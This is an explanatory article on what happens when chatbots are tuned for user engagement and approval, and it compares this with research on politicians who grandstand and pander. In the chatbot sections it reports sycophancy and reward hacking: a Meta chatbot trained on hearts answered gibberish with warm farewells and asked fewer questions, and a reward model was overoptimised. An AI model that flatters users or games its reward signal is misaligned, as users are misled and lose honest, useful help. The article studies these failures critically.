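# What happens when conversational AI is tuned for user attention and approval

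## What does it mean to tune a chatbot for attention or approval?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most widely used ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta AI, run on large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. Their makers keep changing them after release, based partly on how users react. Some reactions are approval signals, which measure whether a user liked a reply, such as a thumbs up or down, a heart, or a vote between two answers. Others are attention signals (the industry says "engagement"), which measure how much people use the product, such as how long a conversation runs or whether the user returns the next day.

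Tuning a chatbot for attention or approval means adjusting it so that these numbers rise. This can go wrong without anyone intending it, because a user may give a reply a thumbs-up for being right or for being pleasant, and the rating doesn't show which. The best-known result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement and distinguish it from sympathy. For example, a chatbot can comfort someone who has quarrelled with a friend without agreeing that the friend was to blame.

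### How a company updates a chatbot

Building a chatbot starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random. Over millions of sentences, training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until "right", "around" and "back" become the likely continuations. After pre-training, the model can continue almost any text, but it has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

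OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update that April, describes the later stages. Engineers first fine-tune the model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People cannot read every reply generated during training, so developers usually build a second model, called a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to predict which reply people will prefer and then scores the replies.

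In practice, developers tune a chatbot on several scores at once. OpenAI lists whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Each score has a weight, and changing the weights changes the chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) set the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They then trained three versions, which gave the predicted chance that the user would respond with a heart a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

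A finished candidate next goes through offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and no real users. OpenAI also runs safety evaluations and has experienced staff talk to the model, a step it calls "vibe checks". The last step is an A/B test, which gives different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their behaviour. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. OpenAI compares the groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, votes between two answers and patterns of use before deciding whether to launch.

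### Where users' reactions come in

User reactions therefore influence a chatbot at two points, as a reward during training and as a criterion for choosing between finished versions. A company could remove every thumbs-up and thumbs-down from its training data and still end up with a chatbot selected for pleasing people, if it always released the version users liked best. This selection is less precise than training because it compares a few versions rather than an enormous number of replies, but it also favors chatbots that please people.

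*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a development cycle at Meta that used both. The chatbots play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and the team's stated goal across 15 versions was more engagement. Hired annotators ranked pairs of replies by how engaging they found them, and a reward model trained on those rankings provided the main training score. The team also trained smaller models on real users' behaviour to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, leave a heart, or give a thumbs up or down. These predictions proved too easy to exploit in reinforcement learning. The team kept only the predictions for continuing and thumbs up, and used them only to help pick the best of several candidate replies, which then became examples for the next round of fine-tuning.

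To decide which versions to release, Meta ran seven-day A/B tests, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. It reported engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the week in which a person used the product, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of use among those who used it at least once. Neither figure is enough on its own. For example, a version that drove away casual users could raise depth while its audience shrank. Seven of the eight versions that Meta tested after the public launch raised both breadth and depth.

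The two entry points overlap, because a reward model can be used at either. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier Meta models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and scored the replies with their heart-predicting model. The average scores closely tracked the real changes in hearts during A/B tests, with a correlation of 0.95. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores, together with other checks, to block a model before it reaches the public.

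### What each kind of signal fails to measure

Approval signals come from a small and unusual share of messages. Han and colleagues report that Meta AI users left hearts on about 0.1% of messages, mostly in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a chat warmly. The reward model trained on those hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It also tended to give low scores to appropriate refusals, since few people send a heart in response to a refusal.

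Thumbs-up ratings have similar problems. Nie and colleagues found that users don't give a thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but do when it then gives a concrete answer, so a model trained to predict these ratings came to score long answers above useful questions. Users also tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you or good night, so a model can easily learn to predict high ratings for pleasantries that weren't the reason for the rating.

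A larger gap in ratings is that they miss what happens after the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of feedback on Claude, found that conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential" drew a higher share of thumbs up than average. The term means a risk that the user comes away with a distorted picture of reality, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. The comparison covers only conversations that users rated, and a potential for harm is not harm. Still, it weakens the case for treating a thumbs up as evidence that a conversation did the user good. Anderson and colleagues add that ratings from a single session cannot capture later regret, or the effect of advice on people outside the conversation.

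Attention signals avoid some of these problems because they cover everyone who uses a product, without anyone having to press a button. But they record use without the reason for it. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results.

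Kohavi and colleagues concluded that Bing should aim for more sessions per user, because satisfied people come back. OpenAI reasons similarly in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It plays down time spent and clicks, and says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but it does track whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, and they do distinguish a useful tool from a frustrating one, at least where people can easily switch to a rival. They are much worse at distinguishing a useful tool from a habit, which is the distinction that matters for a chatbot that offers company or personal advice. Anderson and colleagues point out that retention targets reward continued use even when the person would be better off with less.

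### Proxies and Goodhart's law

All these signals are proxies, measurable quantities that a company optimises in place of what it wants. Suppose a call centre wants to solve customers' problems and starts paying staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour. Before the change, the staff who finished the most calls may well have been the most capable. Afterwards, staff hurry callers off the line and finish more calls without solving the problems. When a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

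A chatbot is tuned with a reward model, which is a proxy for users' reactions. Those reactions are in turn a proxy for how much users benefit. The reward model can mispredict the reactions, and users can react well to responses that don't benefit them.

With Meta's twelfth character model, the reward model's scores no longer matched users' reactions. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old one's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for versions that had done well. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. Training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model overrated. Nie and colleagues then set a rule that a new version's win rate on the reward model should stay below 65%. They could detect the problem because the A/B test measured engagement directly.

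There is no such alarm on the other link. If engagement rises while users' benefit falls, an A/B test that counts engagement will record a success, as Bing's would have done had nobody looked at the search results. Someone has to measure a second thing. The heart experiment at Meta did so, with a separate score for helpfulness:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
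|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are a small example of Goodhart's law. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to earn a heart, because people send hearts when a pleasant chat is ending. Training then taught the chatbot to use goodbyes to earn hearts. In one case, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot answered each time with a warm farewell. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

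The 28% rise in hearts is small in absolute terms, from about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. The 9.7% result is weaker than it looks, because it only just clears the usual statistical threshold and Han and colleagues calculated their margins of error as if every prompt were independent, although one person may send many. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from another reward model. Still, the direction is clear enough, as putting more weight on hearts increased hearts and reduced helpfulness.

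### Why companies use these signals

The alternatives are not obviously better. Companies cannot simply trust their own judgement. Kohavi and colleagues report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, though someone had thought each idea was good. Paid annotators who follow a rulebook may not share ordinary users' priorities, which is the main argument Han and colleagues give for learning from users directly. Outcomes that arrive weeks later would be more informative, but a company has to follow up with users, and few will answer. Thumbs ratings are free to collect, and researchers got 100,000 positive training examples even from Meta's hearts, which users rarely give.

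Companies also have a financial reason to tune for attention and approval. OpenAI says that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term. Approval is also modestly correlated with retention. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day heart ratio went with 8% higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs up and 7% lower for thumbs down. These are only correlations, and cheerful people may both send more hearts and stay longer. But a company that depends on subscriptions will be interested in any signal that predicts who stays. Chai Research, which makes a companion app, credits training on human feedback with raising retention by over 30%.

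The signals are also useful. A thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, and real use reveals faults that offline tests miss. Meta's engineers found in live traffic that their characters were answering Hindi speakers in English. They built training examples from those failures and cut the error rate from 75% to 1.5% on a set of hard cases. Anderson and colleagues, who are severe critics of optimising for immediate approval, still accept it as a reasonable objective for coding, summarising and looking things up. In those tasks the user can often see at once whether the answer is good. Approval is a less reliable guide when users can't judge the answer or would rather not.

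Politicians and other officials who depend on news coverage and votes are in a similar position. The public sees only a fraction of what they do and often cannot judge whether it was wise, but still decides whether they stay in office. Political scientists have spent decades studying how people behave under these conditions, and their findings yield testable predictions about chatbots.

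## How do officials behave when attention is rewarded?

Most of this evidence comes from the United States Congress, whose members face re-election every two years in the House of Representatives and every six in the Senate. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew worked out how members would behave if they were "single-minded seekers of reelection". He expected them to spend a lot of time on three activities. Advertising spreads a member's name and a pleasant image, with little mention of issues. Credit claiming persuades voters that the member personally made something good happen, such as a new bridge. Position taking means publicly declaring a view that voters like, whether or not the member acts on it.

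A member can do all three without changing any laws, although credit claiming is easier for one who has achieved something. Voters can't easily check what members have done. Mayhew wrote that Capitol Hill is for them "a distant and mysterious place" (quoted in Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025, *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*). His argument was about incentives, and it left open how much real work the communication displaces and whether it wins votes.

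### Show horses and work horses

Washington observers had long divided members of Congress into show horses, who get publicity, and work horses, who get things done. The political scientist James Payne tested the idea on 71 House members who served in 1971 and 1972, and later described the results in Reason's *Mister Ed Goes to Washington*. He measured publicity with an index of newspaper coverage across the country, and work by the minutes each member spent in committee and subcommittee hearings. Members who got a lot of publicity did less committee work than average.

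Edward Koch, later the mayor of New York, scored 50.8 for publicity, more than twice the average. He spent 1,735 minutes in hearings, compared with an average of 2,589. Fred Schwengel of Iowa scored 5.2 for publicity and spent 7,314 minutes in hearings, the most in the sample. In the 1972 election, Koch won by more than 70,000 votes and Schwengel lost by 15,000.

Two election results prove little, since districts differ in many other ways, and minutes in a hearing room measure attendance better than useful work. Payne's most interesting finding concerns the reporters, who thought Koch was unusually hard-working. He took an above-average part in hearings with a prominent witness, such as a cabinet secretary, and reporters attended those hearings. They apparently assumed he was just as active in the others. Koch may not have planned this, but his reputation for diligence came from the small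 part of his work that reporters saw.

### Grandstanding and votes

Park (2023), in *Electoral rewards for political grandstanding*, tested systematically whether publicity-seeking wins votes, which Payne had not done, and used a much larger set of data. Grandstanding means using a working occasion, such as a committee hearing, to send political messages rather than to gather facts or make policy. Park opens with a House hearing in October 2021 on the government's response to Hurricane Ida. Representative Ralph Norman had a few minutes to question the head of the federal disaster agency. He used them to list crises at the border, in prices and in Afghanistan, and to accuse the administration of neglecting them. Hearings are useful for studying grandstanding because each member's speaking time is limited, so making a speech leaves less time for questions.

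Park collected 1,026,677 statements that committee members made in 12,821 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. To score them, she showed online workers pairs of paragraphs from a sample of 3,000 and asked which sounded more like grandstanding. She told them to count a statement as grandstanding if it praised or denounced a person or institution, took a policy position on subjective grounds, or asked a question meant to embarrass a witness. Of the 387 people who applied, she hired the 169 who passed a test. They made 30,000 comparisons, and each paragraph appeared in 20 of them.

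Park turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to work out a ranking from contests between pairs:

P(worker picks paragraph 2 over paragraph 1) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ), where x = b(a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the grandstanding scores of the two paragraphs, and b is how reliably the worker tells such paragraphs apart. If the scores are equal, the worker has a 50% chance of picking the second paragraph as the one with more grandstanding. If b is 1 and the second paragraph scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Fitting the model finds the scores that best explain all the choices. Chatbot developers often use the same model to build a reward model from votes between two replies.

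Park then trained text-analysis software to predict the scores from the words alone, and applied it to all the statements. On 300 paragraphs she had kept out of the training, the predicted scores correlated with the human ones at 0.70, which is good but far from perfect. The final Grandstanding Score runs from 0 to 100, with an average of 53.

Park averaged each member's score over a two-year Congress and compared it with their vote share in the election at the end of it. She tested whether the same member did better after a term with more grandstanding than after a term with less. This removes the influence of anything about a member that stays the same, such as charm. She also adjusted for things that change, including seniority, campaign spending, the challenger's experience and how strongly the district leaned towards one party.

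A one-point rise in the score was associated with a gain of 0.07 percentage points in vote share. This is modest in practice, although Park calls it surprisingly large because, by another study's estimate, it equals the effect of almost three extra television advertisements. In 72% of cases, a member's score moved by 4.3 points or less from one Congress to the next, which corresponds to at most 0.3 percentage points of vote share. Very few members made a 20-point jump, which would correspond to 1.4 percentage points. That could decide a close race, but most House races are not close.

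Voters gave no comparable reward for making laws. Park used an established measure of legislative effectiveness, based on how many bills a member introduces and how far they get, with more weight for important bills. She estimates that moving from the bottom of this scale to the top was associated with a loss of 2.4 points of vote share, though the margin of error includes no effect and a gain of up to about 0.9 points.

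Organised donors did the opposite. Political action committees, which raise and donate money on behalf of companies, unions and other interests, gave no more to members who grandstanded. But the same move from the bottom to the top of the effectiveness scale went with about $590,000 more in donations over a term. Park worries that members can satisfy voters with speeches while passing laws that satisfy donors.

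Park describes these findings as correlational. Members might instead grandstand more when they are already popular, but she found no relationship between grandstanding in one term and vote share in the previous election. However, the results were mixed when she allowed each member a separate trend over time, so the basic association is not very robust.

Her other tests suggest that the reward depends on who is watching. The association was positive in hearings where many members spoke, which the media are most likely to cover, and negative in the quietest hearings. It disappeared where a state had just redrawn the member's district, bringing in new voters who had heard less from the member. Survey data suggested that the gains came more from people who had not previously supported the member than from higher turnout among loyal supporters.

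### Personal attacks and news coverage

Grandstanding includes praise and ordinary partisan argument. Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026), in *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, studied the narrower category of personal insults. They collected 2.2 million public statements by members of the Congress that sat from January 2023 to January 2025, in floor speeches, press releases, newsletters and posts on X. They split the text into pieces of about two sentences and had a language model, GPT-4o, label each one.

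A statement counted as a personal attack if it targeted an identifiable person or group and criticised their character, motives or integrity rather than their policies or official actions. For example, calling a representative dishonest would count, but alleging that the representative took illegal campaign contributions would not. Two political scientists labelled 500 statements by hand, and the model's labels for personal attacks matched their agreed labels 97% of the time.

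Personal attacks were rare. About 65% of members used them in less than 1% of their communications, and 35 members never used them. A small group used them often, with some devoting more than a fifth of their posts or press releases to insults.

This group got attention far out of proportion to its size. Jacob and colleagues counted how often the cable channels CNN, MSNBC and Fox News mentioned each member. A member who devoted 5% of communications to personal attacks got about as much coverage as one who devoted 45% to critical debate about policy. The 25 most combative members together got more coverage than the 75 least combative. On X, posts with personal attacks drew an average of 606 reposts and 2,369 likes, compared with 244 and 760 for posts that criticised policy.

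Members who attacked more got more attention but few other benefits. They raised neither more nor less money, introduced and co-sponsored no more bills, and did not grow richer. In the House, they held fewer seats on prestigious committees. They had won by larger margins, but the difference disappeared after Jacob and colleagues adjusted for their tendency to represent safe districts. They did not come from the districts whose voters most disliked the other party. They also talked less about policy, so insults seem to have replaced policy discussion.

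Jacob and colleagues conclude that some members now pursue media celebrity as a goal in itself. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't measure motives. Some members may be seeking support from activists and small donors outside their districts, or misjudging their own voters. Others may be preparing for a media career after Congress, and a one-year measure of wealth would miss those later earnings. The link between insults and coverage is also only a correlation. Insults probably attract coverage, but members who are already famous may also feel freer to insult people.

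### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

One study links political messaging to votes, and the other finds no electoral advantage from personal attacks. They differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Park | Jacob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Grandstanding in House hearings | Personal attacks in speeches, press releases, newsletters and posts |
| Period | 1997–2016 | 2023–2025 |
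| Comparison | The same member in different terms | Different members with one another |
| Election used | After the statements | Before the statements |
| Link with votes | 0.07 points of vote share per point of score | None after adjusting for the district |

The difference between grandstanding and personal attacks matters a lot, because voters may well reward a member for saying things they agree with but not for name-calling. Norman's speech at the hurricane hearing is clearly grandstanding, but most of it would not count as a personal attack, because it criticises what the administration did.

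More importantly, Jacob and colleagues used results from the November 2022 election, but the statements they studied began in January 2023. Their data therefore show that combative members had not been winning by unusual margins, but not whether the attacks gained or lost votes afterwards. Even with later results, a comparison between a few hundred different members could easily miss an effect as small as the one Park reports.

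Together, the studies suggest that people give attention and approval to different things. They watch and share insults but tell pollsters they dislike them. If the same is true of chatbots, a company that tunes for time spent should expect different faults from one that tunes for thumbs-up ratings.

### Disaster relief follows television

Speeches take little effort, so it matters whether news coverage also changes what governments do. This is hard to establish because a severe earthquake would attract both reporters and aid even if officials never watched the news. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, addressed this problem by looking at what else was in the news when disasters struck.

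They give the example of two storms in India. One killed 250 people when there was little other news. American television covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released relief money. The other, in May 1999, killed 278 people on the day a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and its victims got no American relief.

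To see whether this was a pattern, Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about a fifth of them, and the evening news covered about a tenth. The researchers measured competing news by whether a disaster happened around the time of the Olympic Games and by how many minutes the networks were spending on their top three stories. Neither measure is related to how badly people abroad need help, so if relief falls when other news is plentiful, the most likely reason is the lack of coverage.

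During the Olympics, a disaster was about five percentage points less likely to make the news and about six points less likely to receive relief. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief. A disaster at the busiest time for news had to kill about six times as many as one at the quietest.

News coverage makes no difference to relief for most disasters, because they are either so large that relief is certain or so small that it is very unlikely. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by at most about 16 percentage points on average, but by around 70 points for disasters that make the news only when little else is happening. The second estimate has a margin of error of almost 50 points either way, but even the low end is a large effect for the people affected.

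The bias also favours some victims over others. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that, for the same chance of coverage, a food shortage has to kill nearly 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa has to kill 45 times as many people as a similar one in Europe.

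Nobody knows exactly why disaster relief follows news coverage. Officials may want good publicity, or citizens who see the pictures may press them to act. Officials may also treat coverage as an accurate sign of what the public cares about. If so, they are trying to serve the public but still send money to the wrong places. The official who declares the disaster is usually an ambassador, who never has to win votes. A distorted signal can therefore affect officials' decisions even when they aren't vain or ambitious.

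### When coverage improves behaviour

Representatives who get less attention do not serve their voters better, although attention has looked like a bad influence so far. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2010) compares districts that get different amounts of coverage because of geography. The areas where newspapers sell do not match congressional districts. A paper has good reason to report on a district's representative if most of its readers live there, but less reason to report on any one representative if its readers are spread over several districts.

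Where coverage was thinner for this reason, voters were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate them. The representatives also did less for their districts. They were less likely to testify at congressional hearings, which is one way to press a local concern, and more likely to vote with their party.

This appears to contradict Payne's finding that well-publicised members did less committee work, but the difference is probably in how members got their publicity. Payne's members differed partly in how hard they chased reporters, whereas Snyder and Strömberg isolated the coverage a member gets because of where newspapers sell. Members who have to win coverage will do whatever wins it, but those the local paper covers anyway have a reason to do the job well.

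Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, cite suggestive evidence from this research that coverage increased witness appearances by changing what sitting members did, and made voting records more moderate by changing who won elections. Users' reactions affect a chatbot in two similar ways, through training and through the choice of version. The two had different effects in Congress, which is a reason to examine them separately in chatbots.

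Kaplan and colleagues then looked at how House members vote when the public is briefly distracted. They studied 200 natural disasters in the United States and the House's final votes on bills from 2005 to 2017. On an average day, television news spent about 30% of its airtime on politics. Right after a disaster, that share fell, and members became more likely to vote the way their biggest interest-group donors wanted. This happened even when the disaster had not affected a member's own constituents. Kaplan and colleagues found no difference between these bills and those that came up before the disasters.

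Balles, Matter and Stutzer (2024), in *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention*, reached nearly the same result with 666 House votes from 2005 to 2018. Members were more likely to vote against their constituents the more money they had received from groups that opposed their constituents on the issue, and this relationship was stronger when other events crowded politics out of the news. Balles and colleagues attribute most of this to short-term opportunism by members, and less to leaders scheduling controversial votes for busy news days.

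The two teams worked independently but used mostly the same data, so their agreement is weaker support than if they had used separate sources. Neither team can tell whether donations buy votes, because members may already agree with their donors and feel free to vote that way when the public isn't paying attention. In either case, less public attention left more room for other interests to influence votes. A company that stopped using its users' reactions to guide its chatbot would face a similar question about what would guide it instead.

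### Does claiming credit tell voters anything?

Credit claiming is the activity on Mayhew's list where legislators' claims should most closely match what they achieve. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Grimmer, Messing and Westwood, 2012) found that when legislators announce spending for their area, constituents respond more to the number of announcements than to the amount of money. A legislator can therefore gain more from announcing ten small grants separately than from announcing one large grant that is worth more to the district.

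That gives legislators a reason to talk more without achieving more, but Simas and colleagues found that members who claimed more credit were also more effective. They used software to identify credit claims in members' tweets, Facebook posts and email newsletters from 2009 to 2022, and compared these with the same kind of effectiveness score that Park used. The relationship held on all three platforms and when they compared the same member in different terms.

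The relationship is weak. In comparisons of the same member over time, a 1% rise in effectiveness went with a 0.12% to 0.15% rise in the number of claims, so a member who became twice as effective would make only about 10% more claims. Hunt and Miler (2025), whom Simas and colleagues cite, found a similar link in newsletters alone and called it "substantively modest". Still, the link counts against a strict division between show horses and work horses, since some members are both.

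But frequent claimers did not have higher approval ratings. Simas and colleagues think this is because hardly anyone sees the claims. They estimate that only 1% to 5% of constituents subscribe to a member's newsletter or follow the member on social media. When they showed invented posts to survey respondents, credit claims improved people's opinion of the legislator, and more people believed the claims than doubted them.

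A study by Butler and colleagues (2021) helps explain why voters seem indifferent to effectiveness. When researchers told people how productive their representative was, approval of effective representatives rose and approval of ineffective ones fell. In real elections, however, effective representatives did no better than others. Voters seem to care how effective their representatives are but rarely find out.

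People may also assume that a legislator who talks about a problem is working on it. In the first of Simas and colleagues' experiments, with 1,000 participants, posts that only took a position on an issue improved a legislator's ratings, as did posts that claimed credit. Even ratings of the legislator's ability to write and pass laws improved.

Simas and colleagues suggest that members' real claims track their achievements because the claims are partly for audiences other than voters, such as colleagues, journalists and organised interests, who can check them. This is a conjecture, but it fits Park's finding that donors reward effective lawmakers. An audience that can tell good work from bad gives officials a reason to be accurate, even when most voters are not paying attention.

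### Distorted priorities and distorted statements

Rewards from an audience can change what officials work on and what they say is true. These are separate problems, and the evidence is much better for the first.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021), compared US government disaster spending with election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. A government that responds to these rewards will prepare too little, and it can do so without saying anything false. A member who skips a dull hearing, or an ambassador who sends aid to the disaster that is on television, can also distort priorities without lying.

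Officials also make distorted statements. Simas and colleagues mention legislators who claimed credit for spending they had voted against. But the large studies of Congress mostly do not measure honesty. Park's score measures a style of speech, so an accurate statement can score as high as a false one. Jacob and colleagues deliberately ignored whether an accusation was true. Simas and colleagues compared the number of claims with members' overall records, without checking each claim. Formal models of pandering, in which an official knowingly makes a popular but wrong choice, address this problem more directly.

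For chatbots, the two problems call for different tests. Checking answers for errors can reveal that a chatbot told a user a bad plan was sound, but it will not reveal that the chatbot gave a quick, agreeable answer when it should have asked a question first, because that answer may contain nothing false. Meta's heart-trained chatbots, for example, asked fewer follow-up questions.

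## What do models of pandering predict for chatbots?

In 1950, when public fear of Communism was at its height, Governor Earl Warren of California faced a difficult re-election campaign. Opinion polls showed that the public wanted anti-Communist laws, and Warren proposed one requiring every state employee to swear that they were not a Communist. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a plan to demand loyalty oaths from the faculty of the University of California. Bill Snyder (2011) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that the political economist Kenneth Shotts thinks Warren knew the law was likely to be ineffective and went against the spirit of the First Amendment.

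Political scientists call this pandering, which means choosing what the audience already favours despite having information that the audience is wrong. An official who shares the public's mistake isn't pandering, and neither is one who follows the public when it is right. Pandering is hard to observe because researchers can see what officials did but rarely what they believed. Much of the work on it uses mathematical models, in which theorists set out what officials and voters know and want, work out how sensible people would then behave, and change one assumption at a time to see which ones matter.

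### The pandering model

Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron published an influential model of this kind in 2001. Devdariani and Hirsch restate it in a simple form in *Voter Attention and Electoral Accountability* (2022). An official must choose between two policies, only one of which is right for the voters. Voters lean towards the one that is more likely to be right, which makes it the popular policy.

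The official also has private information, such as an expert briefing. This information is always correct if he has high ability and sometimes wrong if he has low ability, though even then it is a better guide than the voters' leaning. Voters don't know which type he is. They see which policy he picks, and they may find out before the election whether it worked. Then they keep him or replace him with a challenger.

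Voters want the most able person in office next term, so they treat an official's choice of policy as evidence of his ability. The popular policy is usually right, so an official who always knows the right answer will usually pick it. An official with poorer information will mistakenly pick the unpopular policy more often. Picking the popular policy therefore makes an official look slightly more able. If a low-ability official's information suggests that the unpopular policy is right, he may help voters by choosing it but lose his job.

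### A worked example

Suppose the popular policy has a 70% chance of being right, and a low-ability official's information is right 80% of the time. The official cares only about re-election, and voters think equally highly of him and his challenger.

His information now points to the unpopular policy. This could have happened because the unpopular policy is right and his information is correct, which has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Or the popular policy could be right and his information mistaken, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The probability that the unpopular policy is right is therefore:

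0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63

An official who wanted the best for voters would choose the unpopular policy. If all officials followed their information, those with high ability would pick the popular policy 70% of the time and those with low ability 62% of the time. Voters who started out giving the official and his challenger each a 50% chance of having high ability would therefore raise their estimate of him to 53% if he picked the popular policy and lower it to 44% if he picked the unpopular one. Either change, though small, would decide the election because the challenger would still be at 50%.

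If voters learn how the policy turned out, the result matters more than the choice. A failure shows that he has low ability, since high-ability officials never fail, and a success raises their estimate to 56%. His chances of re-election are:

| | He picks the popular policy | He picks the unpopular policy |
|---|---|---|
| Voters don't learn the result | 100% | 0% |
| Voters learn the result | 37% | 63% |

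Let r be the probability that voters learn the result before the election. Picking the popular policy gives him a (1 − r) + 0.37r chance of winning, and picking the unpopular one gives him a 0.63r chance. The unpopular policy is better for him only if r is above about 0.79, so below that he will choose the popular policy even though he thinks it is probably wrong.

Better information makes him bolder by lowering the threshold. If his information were right 90% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 0.63, but even perfect information could not bring it below 0.5. Ashworth and Shotts, whose later work Snyder describes, call the underlying problem an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters keep an official who made the popular choice unless events prove him wrong, but keep one who made the unpopular choice only if events prove him right.

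Voters in the model know about this temptation, which limits how much officials pander. If low-ability officials always picked the popular policy, anyone who picked the unpopular one would have to be highly able, and voters would reward that choice. In the example, low-ability officials go against their information about 21% of the time. At that rate, both types pick the popular policy 70% of the time, so voters can learn nothing about ability from the choice alone.

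### When officials follow their information

Officials also stop pandering when the election isn't close. In the example, they pander only if voters put the challenger's chance of having high ability between 44% and 53%. An official who is further ahead can survive an unpopular choice, and one who is further behind will lose whichever policy he picks, unless a success changes voters' minds. Officials who care about the policy itself pander less, because choosing the wrong one leaves them worse off.

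In the original model, the chance that voters learn the result is fixed. Devdariani and Hirsch instead let voters decide whether to make the effort to find out. A sensible voter does so only if the answer might change her vote, so she generally examines unpopular choices more closely than popular ones. If checking takes little effort, she always checks, and the official does best by following his information. If it takes a great deal of effort, she never checks, and the official behaves as he would if nobody could. But if the effort is moderate, her attention can make matters worse, because an official who is ahead may choose the popular policy just to avoid scrutiny. Making information a little easier to find can therefore harm voters, although making it very easy to find helps them.

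Ashworth and Shotts found something similar for news coverage. Accurate reporting usually discourages pandering. But reporters sometimes make honest mistakes, so a politician may avoid a good but unpopular policy for fear that they will wrongly criticise it.

### Do presidents behave this way?

Canes-Wrone and Shotts compared American presidents' positions with opinion polls on 235 budget issues between 1972 and 1999. Presidents and the public agreed only 51% of the time, according to a Newswise summary of the study. Agreement was above 90% on health, crime and Social Security, and 32% on defence spending and foreign aid.

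When the next election was distant, a president's popularity made no difference to how often he took the popular side. When an election was near, presidents with average approval ratings took the popular side most often. Those below 50% did so less often the more unpopular they were, and those at 60% or more did so less often the more popular they were. The model predicts this pattern, since a president in the middle has the most to gain from a slightly better reputation.

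The evidence is good but indirect. The study doesn't show what presidents privately believed, so some of their agreement with the public may be sincere. Causation could also be reversed for unpopular presidents, because taking unpopular positions makes a president unpopular. That wouldn't explain why very popular presidents also departed from public opinion.

Presidents followed the public most on issues that people meet in their daily lives, even though voters are most likely to notice a failure on those issues. But people also hold firmer opinions about them, and in the model, defying a firmer opinion hurts a president more. The public may also be right more often about familiar things. A test of chatbots should therefore separate how firmly the user holds a view from how easily the user can check the answer, because firm views encourage pandering and easy checking discourages it.

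### Politicians and judges

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Maskin and Tirole assume that voters doubt an official's loyalties rather than his ability. All officials know which policy is right for the public, but some want a different one. Maskin and Tirole compare three ways of making two decisions in a row. The public can decide by referendum, leave the decisions to a "politician", who faces re-election after the first decision, or leave them to a "judge", whom nobody can remove.

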